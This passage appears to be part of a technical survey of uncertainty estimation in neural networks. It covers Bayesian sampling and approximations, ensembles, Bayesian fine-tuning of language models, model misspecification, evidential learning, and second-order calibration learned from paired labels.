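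Ordinary training looks for one of those peaks. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

$$-\ln p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i} \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, w) + \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the total log loss and the second is weight decay. A network that minimizes their sum is at a peak of the posterior.

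When data are scarce, the posterior's peak can be a poor substitute for its average. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible at first, and lands heads three times in three tosses. The posterior peaks at a coin that always lands heads, so using only the peak would mean predicting heads with certainty. Averaging over the posterior gives heads a probability of 0.8. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, the peak is at 0.80 and the average is 0.794, so the choice hardly matters.

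### Sampling the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) replaces the integral with an average over sampled networks. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior is highest, and periodically records the particle's position as a sample. If the simulation runs long enough, the particle visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

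Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier to find out what methods that need less computation are approximating (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021). The run used 512 of Google's AI chips and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the average of 720 sampled networks was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 separately trained ones, but its ECE was about the same as that of most methods that need less computation.

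On images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, however, HMC was the worst of the methods compared, and under heavy corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. This was surprising because people often choose Bayesian methods to handle inputs unlike the training data. The sampling may explain part of the weakness. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reexamined the same samples and found that the separate HMC runs differed by up to 8% in accuracy on some corruptions, which suggests that they had explored different regions of the posterior.

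Sampling now takes much less compute than it did then. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes recent samplers that start from trained networks, where the posterior density is already high, and run several chains from different starting points. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) write in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* that, with a good start, sampling takes about as long as the training that precedes it. They collect results in which sampling matches or beats the alternatives on networks with 11 to 73 million weights.

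One of their examples is the language model Llama 3, with 218 million of its 8 billion weights sampled. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but its loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. The main computational burden now comes when the model is in use, because every sampled network has to process every input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this takes up to 1,000 times the computation of a single network, and they concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged for a large network.

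### Gaussian approximations

The Laplace approximation avoids sampling during training. It takes the trained network $\hat w$ as the center of a Gaussian and sets the width from the curvature of the loss around it:

$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat w,\; H^{-1}\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have pinned that weight down and the Gaussian is narrow in that direction. For a million weights $H$ has a trillion entries, so in practice developers simplify it or treat only some of the weights as uncertain. *Laplace Redux* (2021) found the method on par with other approximations, typically at much lower cost, and it works on networks that someone else has already trained.

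The Laplace approximation covers only one peak of the posterior, and its result depends on how the parameters are written. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, consider this dependence arguably its most fundamental flaw. After three heads, for example, the posterior for the coin's bias peaks at 1, but the same posterior written in terms of the log-odds of heads peaks at a bias of 0.8, so the Gaussian would be centred on a different bias.

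Variational inference also uses a simple distribution, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, but fits it by training. It looks for the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[-\ln p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr).$$

The first term is the average loss of networks drawn from $q$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as $q$ moves away from the prior. If $q$ could be any distribution, the minimum would be the exact posterior, so the error comes from restricting $q$ to simple shapes. Each weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of values to learn.

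For years, variational learning did not work well on large language models. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) used it to train models of up to 773 million weights from scratch. The largest reached a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 12.6, against 13.0 with a standard optimizer. This shows that such training is feasible, but not whether the resulting models are well calibrated. In the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, variational predictions were further from HMC's than an ensemble's were, yet they were particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an approximation is close to the true posterior.

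### Dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout switches off random units or weights in a network at each training step to prevent overfitting. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training, running the network several times on each input and averaging the outputs. They interpreted this as a form of variational inference. The method needs no extra training, only the repeated runs. But the developer sets the dropout rate, and a rate of 10% switches off the same share of units whether the network was trained on a hundred cases or a million. The amount of data can therefore affect the spread of the outputs only through the trained weights.

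A deep ensemble is simpler still. The developer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the predicted probabilities. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the storage and ten times the compute to train and run. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues describe ensembles as effective approximations to the posterior predictive distribution, while Sommer and Rügamer reply that they are valid approximations to the posterior itself only in special cases. Each member represents a single peak of the posterior without the spread around it, and all members count equally however well they fit the data.

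In practice ensembles have been hard to beat, but their advantage depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. A single network was highly competitive at finding the answers most likely to be wrong, so that it could decline to give them, but the ensemble was clearly better at recognizing images very different from the training data, such as close-ups of textures. An auditor who only wants to rank ordinary answers for checking would gain little from using ten networks instead of one.

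### Splitting uncertainty by disagreement

An ensemble or a set of posterior samples can be used to compute the entropy split described earlier for the coins, with the model's weights in place of the unknown bias. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their separate predictions. The difference between the two measures how much the members disagree.

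If one ensemble member predicts a 0.9 chance of disease for a patient and another predicts 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both members predict 0.5, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement.

| Probabilities from two members | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
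|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two patients get the same probability of disease, but the split suggests that more training data might settle the first case but would not help with the second.

If that is right, disagreement should be a good guide in active learning, where a model chooses which cases people should label next, but the evidence is mixed. Hofman and colleagues found that total uncertainty did at least as well as the epistemic part alone, and clearly better on tables of numerical data. Ensembles did well on CIFAR-10, but mostly because they were better predictors. Even ensembles trained on randomly chosen cases matched a single network that chose its cases carefully. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that estimates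 of disagreement may also be too poor to guide the choice.

### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Training ten copies of a large language model is too expensive for almost everyone. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune such models, offers a smaller target. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

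A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 correction to it has only 65,536 parameters. Bayesian versions of low-rank fine-tuning put a posterior on the correction alone.

Fine-tuning on small datasets creates a need for Bayesian posteriors and ensembles because it can leave a model overconfident. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on two-choice questions about everyday situations raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but left the model far too confident when it was wrong. Its log loss rose from 1.66 to 2.61, while giving both options 50% every time would have scored 0.69.

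The methods differ in where they put the uncertainty. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$. ScalaBL learns them for only $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. TFB takes a finished adapter and adds as much random noise as it can without reducing accuracy on a reference dataset by more than a set tolerance. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that switches whole ranks on and off at random.

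*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports reductions in ECE of up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion weights, with training that takes about 1.2 times the resources of ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network by 92%. Samplawski and colleagues made a more useful comparison by testing Bayesian methods and temperature scaling on the same tasks. On the question sets that earlier papers had used, a temperature-scaled adapter was about as good as BLoB and TFB at every model size. The Bayesian methods did better than ordinary fine-tuning when there was little training data, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. They were also much slower, because most of them ran the whole model ten times per question.

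Another test added heavy noise to radiology images. The ordinary adapter stayed confident in its wrong answers, while most of the Bayesian adapters became much less certain. Temperature scaling again did nearly as well. That is a reason for caution about the test, because any method that lowers confidence everywhere will look good when it is scored only on errors.

The Bayesian methods showed their clearest advantage in active learning starting from ten labelled examples, where all of them except Laplace achieved a better log loss. Those methods chose examples by disagreement and the others by entropy, so the improvement could come from better choices of examples, better predictions, or both. For someone who only wants calibrated answers, Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature.

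With all these adapters, every sample has the same pretrained weights, so an error from pretraining can appear in every sample without causing any disagreement.

### When the truth is outside the model

Bayes' rule spreads belief over the possibilities that the prior allows. A model is misspecified if none of them matches the process that produced the data. For example, a machine might pick one of two coins at random for each toss, with chances of heads of 0.9 and 0.1, while a forecaster assumes that there is only one coin. After 10,000 tosses, the forecaster's posterior for the coin's bias is centered on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The forecaster is calibrated and almost certain of the bias, but on every toss the stated probability of heads is off by 0.4 from that of the coin being tossed.

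Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) produced this failure with standard methods in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They generated 25,000 inputs, each a single number $x$, and drew two yes-or-no labels for each input from a known probability that varied with $x$, slowly in some places and quickly in others. They then trained an ensemble of networks and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts its prior directly on functions. Both missed the true pattern around $x = 0$ and reported low uncertainty there.

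The Gaussian process failed partly by design. Johnson and colleagues say they chose its prior's length scale, which determines how quickly the functions tend to vary, to make the problem visible. A standard Bayesian check, which compares the probability of the data under each prior, favored a better but still imperfect length scale. A careful user could therefore have caught some of the error, but with real data there may be no obvious list of priors to try. All the methods were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so a reliability diagram would not have revealed the problem. The paper's remedy uses the second label for each input to measure what the model has missed.

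More data does not help when no version of the model is true. Jewson (2026) reviews the theory in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the version of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, however far away that is. The posterior's width is also wrong. For example, if a clerk enters every measurement twice and the model treats all the entries as independent, the posterior will be too narrow by a factor of √2, and its 95% intervals will contain the true average only about 83% of the time.

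A common repair is to temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1:

$$p_\eta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^{\eta}\,p(w).$$

With $\eta = ½$, each duplicated measurement counts once and the intervals are right again. In general, though, no single value of $\eta$ corrects the width for every parameter, and with plentiful data tempering does not move the center. Other methods move the center by replacing the log loss with a loss that gives outliers less influence.

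Research on neural networks has sometimes found that posteriors sharper than the one given by Bayes' rule make better predictions. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of this effect to training on randomly altered copies of images, which in effect gives the model more data than Bayes' rule accounts for.

A more flexible model is less likely to exclude the truth. But many versions of a large network can fit the training data perfectly, and *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) suggests that even the full Bayesian average over them may be poorly calibrated.

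### When every member makes the same mistake

Members of an ensemble usually share the same architecture, training data and objective. If most of the photographs of melanoma in a training set include a ruler, every member can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer and agree that a harmless mole photographed beside one is cancerous. Disagreement measures how much the answer varies between training runs, so it does not detect errors that all the runs produce.

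The training objective is a common source of such errors. Suppose a developer trains ten models to predict how highly people will rate an answer, and raters tend to prefer answers that sound sure of themselves. With enough data, all ten will correctly predict a high rating for a falsehood that sounds sure of itself. A posterior over the weights does not cover the uncertainty that matters here, which is whether ratings were the right thing to predict.

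Agreement in outputs is also weak evidence about what happens inside the networks. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the spread in predictions can vanish as data accumulate while the weights remain undetermined, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. An auditor therefore can't use an ensemble's spread to tell whether an internal feature stands for "tumor".

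Some critics conclude that the posterior should be over something other than weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a single network that generates causal hypotheses about the world, with a distribution over those hypotheses. Such a posterior could also help to bound the probability that an action does harm. The paper warns that a planner searching an overconfident model for the best outcome will find "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Explicit hypotheses would be easier to inspect than weights, but the network still has to be able to generate the true one.

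### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of Bayesian deep learning accept many of these faults but answer that the alternatives share them. A single network trained on photographs with rulers makes the same mistake, and there are no other networks to compare it with. Papamarkou and colleagues add that averaging over architectures as well as weights makes it less likely that every candidate model is wrong in the same way. They also point out that Bayesian methods, unlike conformal prediction, do not need exchangeable data, since the model can describe how cases depend on one another in time or space. This replaces the conformal guarantee with an assumption about that dependence, which can be wrong too.

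The dispute over priors is harder to settle. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) objects that there is no objective way to choose a prior, that the choice matters most when data are scarce, and that a single distribution cannot fully express ignorance. The coin example supports the second point. After three heads in three tosses, the forecaster who began with every bias equally plausible predicts heads with a probability of 0.8, while another, whose prior counts as ten earlier heads and ten earlier tails, predicts 0.57. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, their predictions are 0.79 and 0.75. So the prior matters most when data are scarce, which is also when Bayesian methods help most.

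Defenders see that as an advantage, because a prior lets an expert add knowledge that the data lack. This works well for a coin, but hardly anyone has beliefs about the individual weights of a neural network. The usual Gaussian prior is chosen for convenience, though it seems fairly harmless. Izmailov and colleagues found that results changed little over a wide range of prior variances and with two other prior shapes. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that most of the sampled networks were overconfident but in different directions, so the average could still be well calibrated.

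The other half of the reply is that approximations can be improved, and sampling methods have indeed progressed. Better approximations bring the computed answer closer to the exact posterior, which helps when the error came from a crude approximation. They would not help in the two-coin example, where the forecaster already had the exact posterior and it put almost all its probability on the wrong answer.

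Sommer and Rügamer say the benefit of knowing a language model's epistemic uncertainty is still unclear when the model writes open-ended text, since many different continuations may be equally good. They see a stronger case when the model works as a classifier, for instance in sorting patients by urgency. A hospital with a few hundred labelled cases of its own, too few to set many aside for calibration, would have good reason to try a Bayesian adapter for this task.

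## Estimating how far a prediction is from the true probability

The spread of a Bayesian posterior reliably indicates how far a prediction is from the true probability only if the model's assumptions hold, so some researchers have tried to train networks to estimate that distance directly. A prediction that includes such an estimate is a second-order prediction. For a coin toss, it might give heads a probability of 0.5 and also indicate whether the true probability is almost certainly within 0.02 of that or could be nearly anything.

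### Why one outcome per case is not enough

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose the model gives a large group of scans a probability of 50%. Every scan may be ambiguous, with a true probability of 50%, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to distinguish them. As with the coins described earlier, the model is calibrated in both cases, but in the second its prediction is off by 50 percentage points on every scan.

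If each scan has one label, half the labels are "yes" and half are "no" in both situations. Collecting more scans does not help distinguish the two situations, because they produce the same data.

Johnson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Rina Barber of a limit on methods that compute intervals for the true probability from data in which each input appears once. If the intervals contain the true probability at the stated rate whatever process produced the data, they must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, just as often. For a fair coin, a 95% interval would then have to stretch from 0 to 1 at least nine times in ten. Narrower intervals require assumptions about the process or a different kind of data.

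### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning tries to get second-order predictions from ordinary labels. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. With two classes there are two parameters, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. If $S$ is their sum, the probability of the first class has

$$\text{mean } m = \frac{\alpha_1}{S}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m(1-m)}{S+1}.$$

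Parameters of (2, 2) and (50, 50) both give a mean of 0.5, but the variance is 0.05 for the first pair and about 0.0025 for the second. Users read a large $S$ as a sign that the network has seen a lot of evidence about the case.

The usual training loss for a predicted distribution $Q$ has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\bigl[L(p, y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(Q \,\|\, \text{uniform}\bigr).$$

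The first is the average ordinary loss of probabilities drawn from $Q$. With the Brier score, if $Q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, it equals

$$(m-y)^2 + v.$$

Spread always increases this term, so minimizing it alone leads to a report of complete certainty, however little the data reveal about the case. The second term rewards spread, and the developer sets its strength through $\lambda$, so the resulting variance depends on $\lambda$ as well as on the evidence. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier paper on such losses, describes a general form of this problem, in which a learner minimizes its loss by reporting more or less confidence than it should, and its uncertainty does not shrink as the data grow.

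A cleverer loss would not solve this. Let $L(\hat Q, y)$ be any loss for reporting the distribution $\hat Q$ when the outcome is $y$. If the forecaster's real belief about the coin is $Q$, with mean $m$, the expected loss is

$$m\,L(\hat Q, 1) + (1-m)\,L(\hat Q, 0).$$

This formula depends only on the mean of the belief. A forecaster who is sure that the coin is fair and one who thinks its bias is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, face the same expected loss for every report. The same reports are therefore optimal for both, so no loss on single outcomes can make honest reporting the only optimal choice for each of them. In the terminology of ordinary forecasts, no such loss is strictly proper.

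Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) reach this conclusion with a longer argument in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They also go further, with a theorem that a loss cannot even be proper if it meets either of two conditions. This seems too strong for one of the conditions, because a loss that applies the Brier score to the mean of $\hat Q$ and ignores the spread meets that condition and is proper. But that loss gives no reason to report one spread over another, so the practical lesson is the same.

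Bengs and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the loss, which compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, although the probability itself is never observed. They conclude that learning such a distribution has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, argues in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* that a decision maker needs only the calibrated probability if performance means average loss on outcomes. She still considers the spread of the distribution useful for communicating beliefs and finding out why a model went wrong.

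Johnson and colleagues also trained an evidential network in the one-dimensional test where an ensemble and a Gaussian process had failed. Its uncertainty was high in places where its predictions were accurate, and none of the several values of $\lambda$ they tried made its uncertainty indicate where its predictions were wrong.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Suppose two doctors label each X-ray independently. If all the scans are ambiguous, the pairs yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no occur equally often. If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, the doctors always agree. The second label therefore lets us distinguish these two cases, which we could not do with one label per scan.

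The change in a prediction after seeing one outcome can be used to estimate how far the prediction was from the true probability. For example, suppose a bag holds coins that look alike, half with a 0.9 chance of heads and half with a 0.1 chance. The best prediction of heads on the first toss of a coin drawn from the bag is 0.5. The chance of two heads in a row is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41, so if the first toss lands heads, the prediction for the same coin's second toss rises to 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. If every coin in the bag were fair, the prediction would stay at 0.5.

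Johnson and colleagues turn that movement into an estimate of the variance of the true probability around the prediction:

$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\bigr].$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y, x)$ is its predicted probability after the model is given $y$ as another answer to the same question. For the bag, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This matches the actual variance, since each coin's true chance of heads is 0.4 away from the prediction and 0.4² = 0.16. The formula works because the chance of getting $y$ twice is the average of the squared true probability, and subtracting the square of the average true probability leaves the variance.

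To use this, they train a network to predict two independent answers to each input, seeing the first answer before it predicts the second. They call using the first answer "cheating". Seeing someone else's answer wouldn't improve an expert's prediction, so if it improves the model's, the model must be missing something the expert knows.

The paper calls a model second-order calibrated if its reported means and covariances match those of the true probabilities, over the cases that the model treats alike. The main theorem is that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. The formula turns calibrated predictions of pairs into second-order calibrated estimates, and every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Training therefore needs only the standard log loss, applied to pairs. This does not contradict the result on single outcomes,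 because the expected loss on a pair depends on the variance of the belief as well as its mean.

The variance also limits how often the prediction can be far off. If the pair predictions are calibrated, then for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\Bigl(\,|\hat p - p| \ge \sqrt{V/\beta}\,\Bigr) \le \beta.$$

With a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the true probabilities lie within 0.1 of the prediction. With the bag's variance of 0.16, the 95% bound is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so it rules out no values.

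Paired answers also allow a check that does not rely on the model's own estimate. For a yes-or-no question with outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$, the average of

$$(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$$

over repeated answers to one case is the squared distance between the prediction and the true probability. The noise in the two answers is independent, so it averages out of the product. For the bag, the product is +0.25 when the tosses agree and −0.25 when they differ, and the average is 0.82 × 0.25 − 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.16. For fair coins the average is zero. Fifty coins tossed twice would usually be enough to tell the two bags apart. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's reported variance, so that the resulting intervals hold for a chosen share of cases even if the model is badly calibrated. Their illustration used a million pairs, because tight intervals need a precise correction.

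### Epistemic neural networks

In 2021, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed epistemic neural networks and a different test of whether a model's predictions distinguish missing knowledge from chance. The test scores a model's joint predictions, which are its predictions for several cases taken together. For example, a model might give two patients with the same rare mutation a 50% chance each of responding to a drug. If the drug works either for all carriers of the mutation or for none, the chance that both patients respond is 50%. If the patients' responses are independent, it is 25%. The individual predictions are the same in both situations, but one patient's result helps to predict the other's only in the first.

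Their main design, the epinet, adds to an ordinary network a small one that takes an extra random input. Each value of that input produces a different full set of predictions, much as each member of an ensemble does. The variation between these sets measures the uncertainty.

Johnson and colleagues point out that joint predictions serve mainly to evaluate these networks. Developers train them on single outcomes, and the argument that this leads to good joint predictions assumes that the data came from a process of a known form. An epinet can therefore be confidently wrong for the same reason as a Bayesian posterior whose prior excludes the truth. Pair prediction avoids that assumption but needs two answers for the same case.

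### Tests on images, text and a frozen lake

CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the share of people who chose each label estimates the true probability well. Johnson and colleagues pretrained on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then used half of CIFAR-10H for training and tuning and the other half for testing. They gave every method the same labels, but the other methods treated the two labels in a pair as separate examples. In a harder version, they scrambled the center of each photograph and randomly split each class into three.

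The table compares each method's reported variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over the classes. The two should be equal. The method in the last row uses a network design that tracks how much inputs differ from one another.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
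| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, while its estimated variance stayed the same. Its ordinary calibration error hardly changed either, so a user could not have detected the increase from either number. The better pair network's variance estimates were almost exactly right on both versions, and it was as accurate as the ensemble, classifying 94.9% of the original photographs correctly.

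Johnson and colleagues also computed a second-order version of ECE, which compares reported variance with squared error within groups of similar reported variance. On the original photographs, the better pair network scored 0.009 and its rivals scored between 0.039 and 0.377. The advantage is smaller in some settings. When they scrambled the pictures without splitting the classes, nearly all the uncertainty was the model's own (epistemic), and the single network that counted all uncertainty as epistemic did as well (0.051) as the ordinary pair network (0.056). That comparison used one training run per method.

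The evidential network failed because of a penalty specific to its loss. When people disagreed about a picture, this penalty pushed the prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, including classes nobody had chosen. The network's formula also caps the variance of each class at about 0.02, which was often less than the real error.

The second experiment used text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a true statement chosen at random. The statement might name the digit, spell it or say whether it is even. Any one sentence has a low probability, partly because there are so many ways to phrase an answer, so they used a ratio instead of the variance:

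$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid y, x)}.$$

Suppose a model has no information about a digit, but would use a certain phrase 20% of the time if it were given the digit. The probability of that phrase with any particular digit is 0.02. When the same sentence is supplied as a first answer, the probability rises to 0.2. The uncertainty about wording cancels in the ratio of the two, so $C$ is 0.1, the chance that the digit is right. In general, if the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of generated sentences that could never be correct answers is at most the average of $1 - C$.

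The model had not learned digit 2,506. When it answered "Sure, that's six", the sentence had a probability of 0.8% at first and 3.2% after the model was shown it once, so $C$ was 0.25. The safer guess "That's an even number" scored 0.53. For digit 236, which the model had learned, "That's eight" scored 1.0. Across 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually a little below $1 - C$, as the theory predicts. Filtering by $C$ left fewer false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement among repeated samples.

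A calibrated model can never have a $C$ above 1, but some malformed sentences had a $C$ above 10,000. The model gave them a very low probability as a first answer and an even lower one as a second, because it corrected the mistake. Johnson and colleagues suggest rejecting any answer whose $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

The third experiment tested actions. Demonstrators cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch that moves between episodes. They always know where the patch is, but the model that imitates them sees it only half the time. Crossing the middle earns slightly more than walking around the lake, 20 points against 19, so a plain imitator learns to cross even when it cannot see the patch. Each training pair contained two routes from the same episode, so a first route over the ice showed which squares were safe and made the second more likely to follow the same route. Routes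 across the lake therefore had low scores when the patch was hidden. With a rule that rejected any route whose score differed from 1 by more than 0.05, the model walked around the lake when it could not see the patch and still crossed when it could, though the rule also rejected some safe routes. Johnson and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and show sample routes, but they do not measure how often the rule fails.

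### More than two labels per case

Pairs of outcomes determine the variance of the true probabilities, but not their full distribution. A bag with 32% two-headed coins, 32% two-tailed coins and 36% fair coins has the same mean and variance as the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins. Two or three tosses of each coin cannot distinguish the bags, but four can, because the chance of four heads is 0.343 for the new bag and 0.328 for the old one.

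Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory to any number of labels, $k$. Their predictor outputs a distribution over probabilities, and it is higher-order calibrated if that distribution matches the distribution of true probabilities among the cases that receive the same output. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those cases. The proof makes no assumption about how the data arose, so the standard also applies to ensembles and Bayesian models whose assumptions are false.

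With $k$ labels per case, the distance from full higher-order calibration shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. For yes-or-no questions, 100 labels per case guarantee an extra error of at most 0.1, on a scale where the greatest possible error is 2. Two labels per case are often enough, because the simplest way to split uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts needs only the variance. The aleatoric part is half the rate at which paired labels disagree. In the bag of 0.9 and 0.1 coins, two tosses of the same coin disagree 18% of the time, so the aleatoric part is 0.09. The total variance of a toss is 0.25, and the remaining 0.16 is epistemic.

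A developer can also add this to a finished model, much as Platt scaling corrects its confidence. For each level of prediction, the developer collects cases with $k$ labels each and reports the observed mix of label sets. For yes-or-no questions with two labels per case, the paper's bound shows that about 1,000 cases per level are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. With ten classes and five labels per case, the bound rises to about 278,000 cases per level, so large values of $k$ are practical only for small problems.

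In this work, epistemic uncertainty is the variation in true probability among cases that the model treats as the same. A crude model that gives every patient the same prediction has high epistemic uncertainty, and an accurate second-order report would show this. But the report describes the group, so it cannot show whether a particular patient's risk is above or below the average.

### Checking the reported spread

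*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a standard that requires only one label per case. A model is epistemically calibrated if, among cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the outcome occurs at a rate equal to that distribution's mean. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 0.7 on two groups of equal size. Its members agree on the first group, where the outcome occurs 80% of the time, and disagree on the second, where it occurs 60% of the time. An ordinary calibration test detects no error because the overall rate is 70%. Hoarau's test evaluates the groups separately, so it detects an error in each.

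Hoarau also proves that under epistemic calibration, the spread adds no information about the outcome once the mean is known. The same is true of any second-order calibrated model. For betting on a single outcome, a calibrated 0.5 with a large spread is exactly as useful as a calibrated 0.5 with no spread.

The name is misleading, however, because the test does not show whether the spread is right. A model that describes every fair coin as "0.9 or 0.1, equally likely" passes, since its mean prediction is 0.5 and the coins land heads half the time. Another form of the definition requires the reported variance to equal the average squared gap between the individual predictions and the observed frequency. For this model, both are 0.16. But the frequency is measured across the whole group of coins, and the spread of the individual predictions around it need not match any real difference between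 coins. Only repeated tosses of the same coin would reveal the mistake.

The standard is still useful as a stricter test of the mean. Hoarau found that, on CIFAR-10 images, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well, while random forests did worst among the methods the theory covers. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect on simulated data that suited its assumptions, but second to last among those methods on the images. The number of groups to compare can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble, which limits how fine the test can be.

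Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, ask how many pairs it takes to measure second-order calibration error itself. Without some kind of smoothing, the worst-case error of the measurement need not shrink at all as data accumulate. They therefore add a little random noise to the model's reported mean and variance, and use the noisy values both in the test and in deployment. With $n$ pairs, the error of their estimate then shrinks at least as fast as

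$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and they prove that no method can beat $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the worst case. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes four times as many pairs, which is also the rate they find for ordinary calibration error. The result covers only models with the added noise.

The same calculation gives a correction called second-order Platt scaling. In a simulated task with an ensemble of 20 networks, each trained on 24 examples, the ensemble's reported variance had a correlation of 0.10 with the true variance. A correction fitted on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

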